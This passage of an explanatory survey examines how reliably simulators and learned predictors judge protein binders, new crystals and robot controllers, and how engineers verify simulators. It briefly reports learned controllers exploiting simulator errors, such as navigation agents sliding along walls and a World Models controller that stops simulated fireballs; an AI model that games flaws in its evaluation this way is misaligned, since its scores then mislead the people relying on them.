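where d depends on the size of the confidently predicted region. A pair with no error gets 1, and a pair with an error equal to d gets 0.5. The score therefore depends on the part of the contact that the predictor is sure about.

The researchers measured each score by its average precision. To calculate this, they go down the ranking, note the share of designs up to and including each real binder that bound, and average those shares. If the only two binders rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. ipSAE's average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE.

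Shanehsazzadeh later improved on this by combining ipSAE values from three newer predictors. On 3,532 designs from the same dataset, the combination had an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. Claude chose its designs using this score, with a small addition for agreement with the intended pose.

On Claude's own designs, the three-predictor score reached 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. These designs had already passed a filter based on the same predictors, so their scores were all fairly high and did less to distinguish them. Seven other predictors not used in Claude's ranking score did slightly better together, at 0.57, perhaps because the filter had not narrowed the range of their scores in the same way.

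The scores were worse at predicting which targets would fail. Designs for MBP and two other targets with very low success rates had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, a growth factor, was only slightly higher, at 0.72, yet 54 of 90 designs bound. Among designs that did bind, the score had a rank correlation of 0.16 with binding strength. A designer can use the score to choose which 30 proteins to make for a target, but would learn little from it about whether any of them will bind tightly.

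Computed success rates are even harder to compare between papers, because each group can choose its own predictor and thresholds. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that these choices change how successful a design method appears. They propose a shared set of tasks and criteria, so that a method can't look better merely because it was judged more leniently.

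## How well do simulators judge new materials?

Protein designers can make hundreds of designs by putting different DNA into the same bacteria, but each new crystal may need its own recipe of powders and temperatures. Laboratories have therefore tried to make very few of the crystals that AI systems propose. Simulators can calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms quite accurately, but they are much worse at predicting whether anyone can make the material.

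### From neural network to real crystal

Researchers searching for new materials often score candidates with a learned interatomic potential, a neural network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. The network is trained on calculations from density functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to calculate a material's energy from the density of its electrons. DFT calculations only approximate a real crystal, and they usually assume it is at absolute zero.

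The potential is a surrogate for DFT. It takes milliseconds where DFT takes hours, according to *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025). On familiar structures, the error it adds is typically far smaller than DFT's own error. Riebesell (2025) compared several kinds of model for predicting which crystals are stable and found that potentials trained on many elements were the most accurate.

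DFT's own errors come partly from an approximate formula for how electrons interact. One popular formula makes chemical bonds slightly too weak. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) found that its predicted volumes for 1,152 crystals were off by an average of 4.02%, and that a learned correction reduced this error to 1.78%.

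Temperature adds another error. Chemists make most inorganic crystals in a furnace, where heat favors disorder. If two elements share a set of positions at random and in equal amounts, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by

kT ln 2

per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000°C, this is 76 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). In MgTi₂NiO₆, magnesium and nickel fill 2 of every 10 positions, so disorder between them is worth about 15 meV per atom. A DFT calculation at absolute zero leaves this out and puts each element in its own fixed positions.

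### Why a stable crystal may be impossible to make

Materials scientists call a compound stable if no mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest energies that any mixture can reach form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it. Suppose DFT gives two known compounds, A₃B and AB₃, energies of −60 meV per atom relative to the pure elements. An equal mixture of them then also has an energy of −60 meV per atom. If DFT gives a proposed compound AB an energy of −70, AB counts as stable by 10 meV per atom. But if DFT is right about A₃B and AB while the true energy of AB₃ is −90, the mixture's energy is −75 and AB is unstable.

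This test compares only the energies of finished compounds. It doesn't show whether the ingredients will react fast enough, evaporate first, or form some other compound and stop there. A material can also last without having the lowest energy. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but its atoms can't easily rearrange into graphite.

### False minima in learned potentials

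Learned potentials can also produce structures that DFT would rule out. In *Global properties of the energy landscape*, Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025) tested seven potentials on six small molecules, including ethanol, paracetamol and aspirin. They first used DFT to find 28 energy minima across the six molecules, arrangements where any small movement of the atoms raises the energy. They also found 67 transition states, the high points on the easiest routes between minima.

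They then explored each potential with basin hopping. This search twists parts of the molecule around its bonds by random angles, moves the atoms along the predicted forces until those forces vanish, and then accepts or rejects the result. Such twists shouldn't break or form bonds. Cărare and colleagues therefore counted a structure as unphysical if its bonds had changed or if a hydrogen atom had more than one bond.

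All seven potentials produced unphysical minima, while GFN2-xTB, a conventional semi-empirical method, produced none. It simplifies the quantum mechanics and fits some parameters to data, but it still calculates the electrons' behavior, which probably explains why it handled unfamiliar arrangements of atoms better. Even so, its predicted time for one sequence of shape changes in salicylic acid at low temperature was off by a factor of about a thousand.

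A search for low energy is especially likely to end in a false minimum. Suppose a twist pushes a hydrogen atom too close to an oxygen atom. The true energy rises steeply, but a potential with no similar training examples may predict a dip. The predicted forces then pull the atoms into the dip. The search stops at the bottom because the predicted forces there are zero, as they would be at a real minimum.

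Leaving can be very difficult. Basin hopping accepts a step that raises the energy by ΔE with probability

exp(−ΔE/kT)

Cărare and colleagues ran their search at a temperature of 100 kelvin. If a false minimum were 0.1 electronvolts below the real ones, the search would accept a step back to a real one about once in 110,000 tries, and each run had only 100 steps. William Punch's carbon search had much the same problem with an older energy model. It put every atom at the same point.

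More training data helped only partly. Cărare and colleagues added structures from the routes between minima. The retrained potentials matched more of the DFT minima but also produced more unphysical ones, and every potential still missed over half of the transition states. The study didn't test crystals, so it doesn't show how often a materials search would fail this way. A DFT calculation on the winning structure should catch most false minima, because the DFT forces would usually push the atoms away from that structure.

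### Searching for bad structures on purpose

Cezar and colleagues search deliberately for structures that a potential gets wrong, which chemists call adversarial structures. Their warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble of potentials, measured by the spread of the predicted forces. This spread usually understates the real error, so they convert it with

calibrated uncertainty = a × spread^b

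where they fit a and b to structures whose errors they know. An optimizer then moves the atoms to minimise

(calibrated uncertainty − target error)²

A more trusted method calculates the correct forces for the resulting structures, which join the training data, and the cycle repeats.

The target is a moderate error because the most extreme structures often have overlapping atoms, and training on their huge forces can make a potential less accurate overall. The calibration also becomes unreliable for large errors. In a test on liquid water, the real errors were close to the target with calibration and about twice the target without it.

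Cezar and colleagues then trained potentials for water starting from a single structure. With one type of neural network, every potential ran stably for two nanoseconds once the training set reached about 80 structures. An older type needed 220 or 350 structures, depending on the target error. In an earlier study that used 10,000 structures and a simpler model of water, the older type stayed stable for only a quarter of a nanosecond on average.

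A model that simulates water stably could still have false minima elsewhere. If every model in the ensemble predicts the same false minimum, a search guided by their disagreement would not be directed to it.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME project used learned models to search for new crystals. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported that large networks made the search for materials about ten times more efficient. Aykol (2024), a member of the team, writes that a model filters the proposed crystals and DFT then checks those that pass. This process found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Only about 400,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another.

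Confirming structures with DFT reduces the concern about false minima in the learned model. The main criticism is about how DFT calculations differ from real crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list of 384,870 stable structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Nearly 11% of the structures contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, many of which are too scarce to use.

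They also found that many entries put very similar metals in separate positions, though these metals would almost certainly mix at furnace temperatures. Such ordering makes a crystal less symmetric. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry, compared with only one of the 24 most common types in the main database of experimentally known crystals.

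Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known structure. The sample is small, and the result is consistent with as few as 74% of all entries having known structures. Putting different elements in a known structure can also produce a new compound, and they were impressed that GNoME had identified new compositions for one complex family of alloys. Still, the check makes it unlikely that most entries have new structures.

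Other laboratories had independently made several hundred of the crystals GNoME predicted by the time of publication. We can't calculate a success rate from this count, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

### The A-Lab's disputed syntheses

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, provided a more direct test. Szymanski and colleagues chose compounds that DFT placed on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software compared each pattern with those expected from known and predicted crystals. In 2023, the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days, and it later made two more with human help.

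Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 was new. They examined the 36 products that the team had classed as full successes and found at least one problem with 35:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Very poor match to the measured X-ray pattern | 18 |
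| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is one of the clearest cases. If its magnesium and nickel were ordered as DFT predicted, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees. The peak is missing, and the rest of the pattern fits a disordered blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years.

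Other cases are harder to settle. Five products were lead-antimony oxides related to the pigment Naples yellow, and one of them also contains tin. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony have 50 and 51 per atom, so ordered and disordered arrangements of the two elements look almost identical in X-ray data. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known disordered version because it explains the data without a new material. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and don't claim that their fits are definitive.

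The A-Lab team replied formally in 2026 in *Author Correction*, where Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and a success rate of 63%. They changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

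In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty, but they and their critics still define success differently. They count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, since standard DFT can't represent a position that two elements share. The 63% is therefore reasonable evidence that DFT can pick compositions that form the expected type of crystal, but poor evidence that it predicts which atom goes where.

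Among the 57 targets, calculated stability had no clear relationship with success. All of them had passed the same narrow filter, which makes a relationship hard to detect, as it did for Claude's protein binders. The team also didn't try to make compounds that were clearly unstable according to DFT for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the DFT filter improved the odds. Many targets had the same composition as a previously reported compound, or a closely related one, which may have made them easier to make than a typical GNoME crystal.

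Most of the 17 failures had little to do with DFT. Eleven involved reactions that were too slow, one an ingredient that evaporated, and one a product that melted and failed to crystallise. Another target was slightly unstable according to DFT itself. The team attributed the other three failures to errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists make it routinely. This error in the energy of a competing compound made the target look stable, as in the example of AB and AB₃.

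### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with a requested property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, its developers, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), requested several values of the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression from all sides. They filtered tens of thousands of candidates down to 75, tried to make four, and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆, whose bulk modulus they then measured. They had requested 200 gigapascals (GPa), and DFT predicted 222 GPa.

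The measurements averaged 158 GPa, and the highest was 169 GPa. Zeni and colleagues prefer the highest value because the powder sample probably contained gaps that made it softer. That value is within 20% of the requested one, as they report, but 24% below the DFT prediction. The average is 29% below the prediction.

The measurement also depended on DFT. Pressing a tiny tip into the sample gives its Young's modulus E, or stiffness when stretched, and the bulk modulus is

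K = E / (3(1 − 2ν))

where ν describes how much the material narrows when stretched. Zeni and colleagues took ν = 0.30 from DFT. If the true value were 0.33, the same measurement would give 199 GPa instead of 169.

The sample was disordered, unlike the predicted crystal. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material wasn't new either. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms in the crystal didn't vibrate, which is impossible. Assuming realistic vibrations, Juelsholt found a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, close to a compound that chemists had described by 1972 and that was in MatterGen's reference data. That compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa.

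Some of the gap between 222 and 169 GPa may therefore come from comparing different compositions. Disorder probably explains little of it, because DFT gave almost the same value, 219 GPa, for two other arrangements of the same atoms. A simulation can apparently have the atoms in the wrong places and still give a useful estimate of stiffness.

### Success rates in 2026

These experiments don't establish a general success rate for predicted materials. MatterGen's one success in four attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The A-Lab's rate also depends on how many recipes it tried for each material, since only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their targets.

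The newest results are no easier to interpret. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) reports on ElementsClaw, a Chinese AI agent that screened 2.4 million crystals and predicted 68,000 superconductors. The researchers made four and confirmed that all of them superconduct, at temperatures up to 6.5 kelvin. The report doesn't give the number of failed attempts, and the four are a tiny share of the candidates. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the crystals it screened, 24,000 of the 68,000 candidates would be false positives.

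Language models can now find stable candidates by themselves, but they rarely find ones with a plausible synthesis route. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tests whether models can find insulating materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. Seven models each averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run that passed the computed tests. Only one of the materials, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the proposed materials in its laboratory.

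## How well do simulators judge robots and their controllers?

A robot's success depends on hundreds of small movements, each chosen in response to the last, whereas a crystal's energy depends on one arrangement of atoms. If a simulated hand slips by a millimetre less than a real one would, the controller (the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands) receives different readings and sends different commands, and the two hands may soon be moving differently. However, one robot can run many controllers in an afternoon, so researchers can compare simulated and real scores directly.

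### Contact, friction, delay and sensing

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the causes of the sim-to-real gap. One of the main causes is physical contact. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. To save time, simulators usually treat contacts as single points or small springs, which can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that wouldn't hold.

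A gripper that squeezes an object between two fingers can hold a weight of up to

2 × μ × N

where N is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. With a force of 5 newtons and a μ of 0.5, it can hold about 510 grams. If the true μ is 0.4, it can hold only about 410 grams, so a 450-gram bottle that is secure in the simulator falls out of the real hand. Unlike a small error in the shape of NASA's antennas, a small error in friction can turn a success into a failure. An optimizer that rewards a gentle grip will also push the force down towards exactly this limit.

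Delay is another cause. If commands reach the motors 50 milliseconds late, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres before it responds. A balancing robot may correct a lean that has already changed, overshoot, and start to rock. Real motors also differ from their models. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, notes that simulators often simplify or omit the imperfect behaviour of electric motors, so the same command produces a different force on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors just when a robot needs to accelerate.

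Simulators also often supply exact positions that real sensors can't measure. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that the wheel and motion sensors on a small wheeled robot gave its position with an error of about 40 centimetres. The robot needed to stop within 20 centimetres of a target, so they had to add a laser scanner, which cut the error to 7 centimetres.

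Feedback can also make up for simulation error, because a controller that keeps measuring and correcting doesn't need a perfect prediction. Controllers trained in simulation have guided four-legged robots over rough ground and beaten human champions at drone racing, and the tokamak controller worked on the real machine without further training.

### Jakobi's unreliable simulator

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) argued that a simulator can be wrong about many things as long as the controller can't rely on them.

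Random noise alone had not been enough. In earlier experiments, reported in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey made some simulations noisier than the real world. The extra noise was there in every trial, so some controllers evolved to use it and failed badly on the real robot. Jakobi's new method instead changed the simulator from one trial to the next.

The test used a Khepera, a round robot less than 6 centimetres wide. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Jakobi never simulated the junction. When the robot reached the end of a simulated corridor, the program turned it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze would have an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall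 high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. A controller that used those readings would fail in some trials. The search averaged each controller's results over ten trials, so it favoured controllers that ignored the readings.

Jakobi also varied the features that the simulator did model, but by smaller amounts. Each trial had a slightly different wheel speed, sensor range and corridor width. The search took about four hours on a workstation, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

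A typical evolved controller then succeeded in all 60 trials on the real Khepera. Twenty of them used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation, where widths ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres. Sixty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

Jakobi judged success only by whether the real robot did the task, and did not compare real and simulated scores. A high score in this kind of simulator is therefore good evidence that a controller does not rely on the randomized features, but poor evidence of how fast or smoothly the real robot will move. Someone also has to identify those features, and if they vary too much, no reliable controller evolves.

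### Scoring the expected gap

In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) used tests on the real robot to find where the simulator was unreliable. They suspected that the best simulated scores often came from badly modelled physics. The two main goals of their search were therefore a high simulated score and a small expected difference between simulated and real behaviour. The search preferred one controller to another only if the first was at least as good on both goals and better on at least one.

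Testing every controller on the robot would take too long, so the search tests a few, measures how far their real behaviour departs from the simulation, and fits a surrogate model that predicts this difference for the others. Koos and colleagues tried this method on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, they found controllers that performed well and transferred well after about ten experiments on the real robot.

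The tokamak team had to know in advance where its simulator was unreliable, whereas Koos and colleagues could discover this during the search. However, their method penalizes any large difference between simulated and real performance, so a gait that works much better on the real floor than in the simulator would look like a poor candidate.

### Randomizing the physics

Domain randomization applies much the same idea as Jakobi's to modern simulators and neural networks. For each simulated run, the program draws new values for uncertain quantities such as friction, mass and delay. The search looks for the controller with the highest average score over all draws. Since the controller doesn't receive the values, it must either work for all of them or infer them from how the robot has just moved.

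OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) shows how much randomizing a simulation can help a controller work on a real robot. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row without dropping it. The team trained the controller only in simulation, and randomized the block's size and weight, the friction, the motors and the images. On the real hand, it reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for a controller trained without randomization.

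The simulator still predicted the controller's performance poorly. In simulation, even with the randomization, the median was the full 50. As with Flynn's genetic circuits, varying the parameters can't supply missing physics. If the simulator treats a soft fingertip as rigid, changing the friction coefficient won't make the fingertip bend.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested how well a simulator judges robot controllers. They scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator used for a 2019 navigation competition. They then ran nine controllers over the same routes in the real room and in the simulation. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

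They scored each controller on how often it reached the target, and also on its path efficiency:

efficiency = success × shortest path / path taken

A robot that travels 10 metres to reach a target 8 metres away scores 0.8 for efficiency, and one that fails scores 0. Kadian and colleagues found that the correlation between nine controllers' simulated and real scores was 0.60 for efficiency but 0.18 for success. Nearly all the controllers almost always succeeded in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

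Much of the problem was that simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them instead of stopping, a convenience borrowed from video games. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around a corner was scored as if it had cut through the wall. The controllers had learned to exploit this, like the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes. The real robot couldn't slide in this way because its bump sensors stopped it at the first touch.

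The team tried Habitat with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of motor noise, and kept the combination that best matched the real results:

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of controllers in the wrong order, by efficiency (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

Choosing the best of 22 combinations on the same real runs can exaggerate the improvement, as the optimizer's curse predicts. This is probably a small problem here, because neither the winning combination nor the original had motor noise, so they differed only in sliding, and there was a good physical reason to remove sliding. The small number of controllers is a bigger problem, because with only nine, a measured correlation of 0.84 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real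 Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) nevertheless removed sliding for its own tests.

A controller with a depth camera had the highest real efficiency, 0.74, and ranked first in both versions of the simulator, so either version was enough to choose the best controller. But its lead was only 0.81 to 0.80 in the original simulator, compared with 0.70 to 0.64 after the change.

Sliding also seems to have hurt judging more than training. The three controllers that trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, while the six that trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of noise, so the difference doesn't show that sliding helped.

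### Ranking general-purpose controllers

Newer controllers are often vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They can attempt many tasks, which makes testing on real robots slow and testing in simulation attractive.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five such controllers in three simulators and on a real arm. The nine tasks include picking up objects and opening and closing things. The researchers varied the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects, and ranked the controllers separately for each kind of change.

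They also measured how serious the ranking mistakes were. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains the usual measure, mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, it considers the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate. It then averages these differences over all controllers. If three controllers really succeed 60%, 55% and 20% of the time, swapping the first two gives a violation of 0.03 and swapping the last two gives 0.23, although each swap is a single mistake.

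The last column below is calculated from the published rankings:

| Simulator | Average correlation with real success | Average rank violation | Real best controller ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

The simulators differ much less in the last column than in the others. REALM and VLA-Arena ranked the same controller, π0.5, first every time, and it actually was the best in three of the four rankings. Their success at picking the winner is therefore little evidence of whether they could pick between controllers closer in performance.

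The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the wording changed but only 0.24 when the images changed. Only REALM correctly reproduced which changes hurt performance most (unfamiliar objects) and least (altered images). The real results are also uncertain, because each controller had only five real trials per task and kind of change. Over nine tasks, two controllers with success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for it to be clear which was better.

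Training the controllers briefly on data from REALM raised the simulator's average correlation to 0.88, perhaps because the unfamiliar look of simulated images no longer made them fail. Too much of this training made the simulator less reliable for judging the controllers, as they began to repeat fixed movements.

Another test of SIMPLER's approach gives a somewhat better result. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares simulated and real rankings of five controllers and finds a Kendall correlation of 0.60, meaning that 8 of the 10 pairs of controllers rank in the same order in both. Keeping only the test conditions that a reference controller could solve did not improve the correlation.

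Reported correlations are higher when researchers build the simulator from scans of the real test scene. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports at least 0.897 in tests that include soft objects. An operator placed the real objects by overlaying the simulated scene on live video, so the simulated and real trials started almost identically.

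A high correlation can be misleading when it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that in reality controller A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. A simulator that predicts 80% and 10% for A, and 90% and 20% for B, ranks the worse controller first on both tasks. Yet the correlation across the four results is 0.96, because both the simulated and real success rates are much lower on the hard task. WorldComposer's correlation of 0.91 covers several levels of difficulty, although its rankings of the controllers also matched the real results.

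Some simulators have had very little checking against real robots. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulated and real results on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two controllers succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, given a robot's or player's actions. It needs no equations for contact or friction, but it can be wrong wherever the recordings are sparse.

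*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the classic example of a controller exploiting simulation error. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They then evolved a controller entirely inside the model. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and could even make a fireball disappear as it formed, but none of this worked in the actual game.

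Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. It gives probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely outcome:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller looked nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the game than random play, which scored 210. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made the exploits unreliable, much as Jakobi's variations had. Too much randomness made the model so hard that the controller learned less. Anyone choosing a temperature by scores in the model would have picked the worst one, so finding the best one required tests in the game.

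Current world models generate video of what a robot's cameras would see. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran robot controllers inside such a model and used a vision-language model to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The resulting rankings of the controllers matched their real-world rankings. The world model showed arm movements accurately but had trouble showing realistic interactions with objects.

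*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, each with 90 sessions. However, the model received each controller's complete sequence of actions in advance. Those actions can hint at the outcome, since a robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the controller chooses each action from the frames generated so far. An early mistake in the video can then change all the later actions and frames. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such errors accumulate over long runs and that showing the model more of the past reduces them.

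Video models also tend to be too generous. In tests by *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models often showed a successful grasp when the robot had actually missed. The fitted line was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

so a controller that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. At 90%, the error almost disappears. Training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The reference was a conventional simulator, so these figures leave out that simulator's own errors. *RoboScape* (2025) also uses a simulator as its reference. It reports a correlation of 0.953, but for versions of one controller saved at different stages of training, which may be easier to tell apart than rival controllers of similar skill.

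Most of these studies score controllers that developers had trained elsewhere. The model failed in Ha and Schmidhuber's study, where the controller had trained inside the model that scored it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the video. A correlation of 0.98 for existing controllers doesn't rule out such misranking.

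### A humanoid tested only in simulation

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

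The new scenes had different rooms, lighting and layouts, so a model couldn't succeed by memorizing a scene. But the scenes all ran in a simulator, and a trick that depended on the simulator's contact physics could carry over from the practice notes to the scored episodes. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart, but a real part could jam or slip in ways that the simulated one did not. The 61% is good evidence that language models can plan and program a humanoid's movements, but much weaker evidence of how often a real G1 would succeed.

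The same model has also controlled real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which the model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The robot and tasks differed from those in the simulated test, so the gap between 61% in simulation and 41% here doesn't measure simulation error. XDOF's tasks included tying a knot in a rope and spreading out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. In the simulated test, no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth is hard both to simulate and to handle, and only a test with a real G1 could show how much each difficulty contributed to that failure.

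## How is a simulator validated before its verdict is trusted?

A laboratory can run a robot controller dozens of times in an afternoon to find out whether the simulator overestimated its performance, but the designer of an aircraft wing or a knee implant has to decide how far to trust the simulator before there is a wing or implant to test. Engineers therefore check the simulator itself by testing the program on problems with known answers, estimating the numerical error in the calculation they care about, and then comparing the results with experiments.

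Engineers check a simulator's numerical error before comparing its results with experiments because errors can cancel. If a coarse mesh makes the simulator overstate drag by 5% and a wrong equation makes it understate drag by 5%, the result will match a wind-tunnel test almost perfectly, but the errors might not cancel for a different wing.

### Problems with known answers

In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) recommends testing a program by repeating a calculation with finer and finer steps or grids and checking that the error shrinks at the expected rate.

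The simplest check of a program uses a problem that somebody has solved exactly. Suppose a ball moves horizontally and only drag slows it, so that its speed v follows

dv/dt = −kv²

The exact solution is v = v₀/(1 + kv₀t), where v₀ is the starting speed. With v₀ at 50 metres per second and k at 0.01 per metre, the speed after 2 seconds is 25 metres per second. Euler's method with time steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 seconds gives answers that are too low by 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. The error halves each time the step halves, as theory predicts for this method. If a program's errors were 0.54, 0.32 and 0.21, they would be approaching about 0.1 instead of zero, so the program would probably contain a mistake.

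Most realistic equations have no exact solution, but a tester can manufacture one by choosing the answer first. For example, the tester might decide that the speed should be 50 + sin t. This doesn't satisfy the drag equation, so the tester works out what extra acceleration would make it do so:

s(t) = cos t + k(50 + sin t)²

The tester adds s(t) to the program's equation, runs it, and checks that the calculated speed approaches 50 + sin t at the expected rate as the time steps shrink. No real ball moves like this, but the test checks only the program's mathematics. If the drag term had the wrong sign, the calculated speed would quickly depart from 50 + sin t.

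Such a test covers only the code it runs, so a test of free flight would not have revealed the collision bug that threw Karl Sims's creatures into the air.

Engineers can also compare results from programs that different teams wrote. Diskin, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows*, calculated the airflow around a standard wing section and a flat plate with two NASA programs and one from DLR, the German aerospace centre. As they refined the grids, the solutions appeared to converge on the same result, which makes a serious bug in any one program unlikely. However, all three programs used the same approximate turbulence model, so their results would also agree if that model were wrong.

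### The error in one calculation

Flow programs divide space into a grid of cells, and smaller cells usually give smaller errors. An engineer can estimate the remaining error by repeating a calculation on several grids. Suppose the drag coefficient of a wing comes out as 0.0300 on a coarse grid, 0.0260 when the cells are half as wide, and 0.0250 when their width is halved again.

The result changed by 0.0040 at first and then by 0.0010. If the error is proportional to the cell width raised to some power p, known as the order, then

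p = ln(0.0040/0.0010) / ln 2 = 2

so halving the cell width cuts the error to a quarter. Extending the pattern to cells of zero width gives a drag of 0.0250 − 0.0010/(2² − 1), or about 0.0247.

Engineers usually report the remaining uncertainty as a grid convergence index, which Roache proposed. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial for users of flow software, explains how to calculate it. For the finest grid here, it is

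1.25 × (0.0010/0.0250) / (2² − 1) = 1.7%

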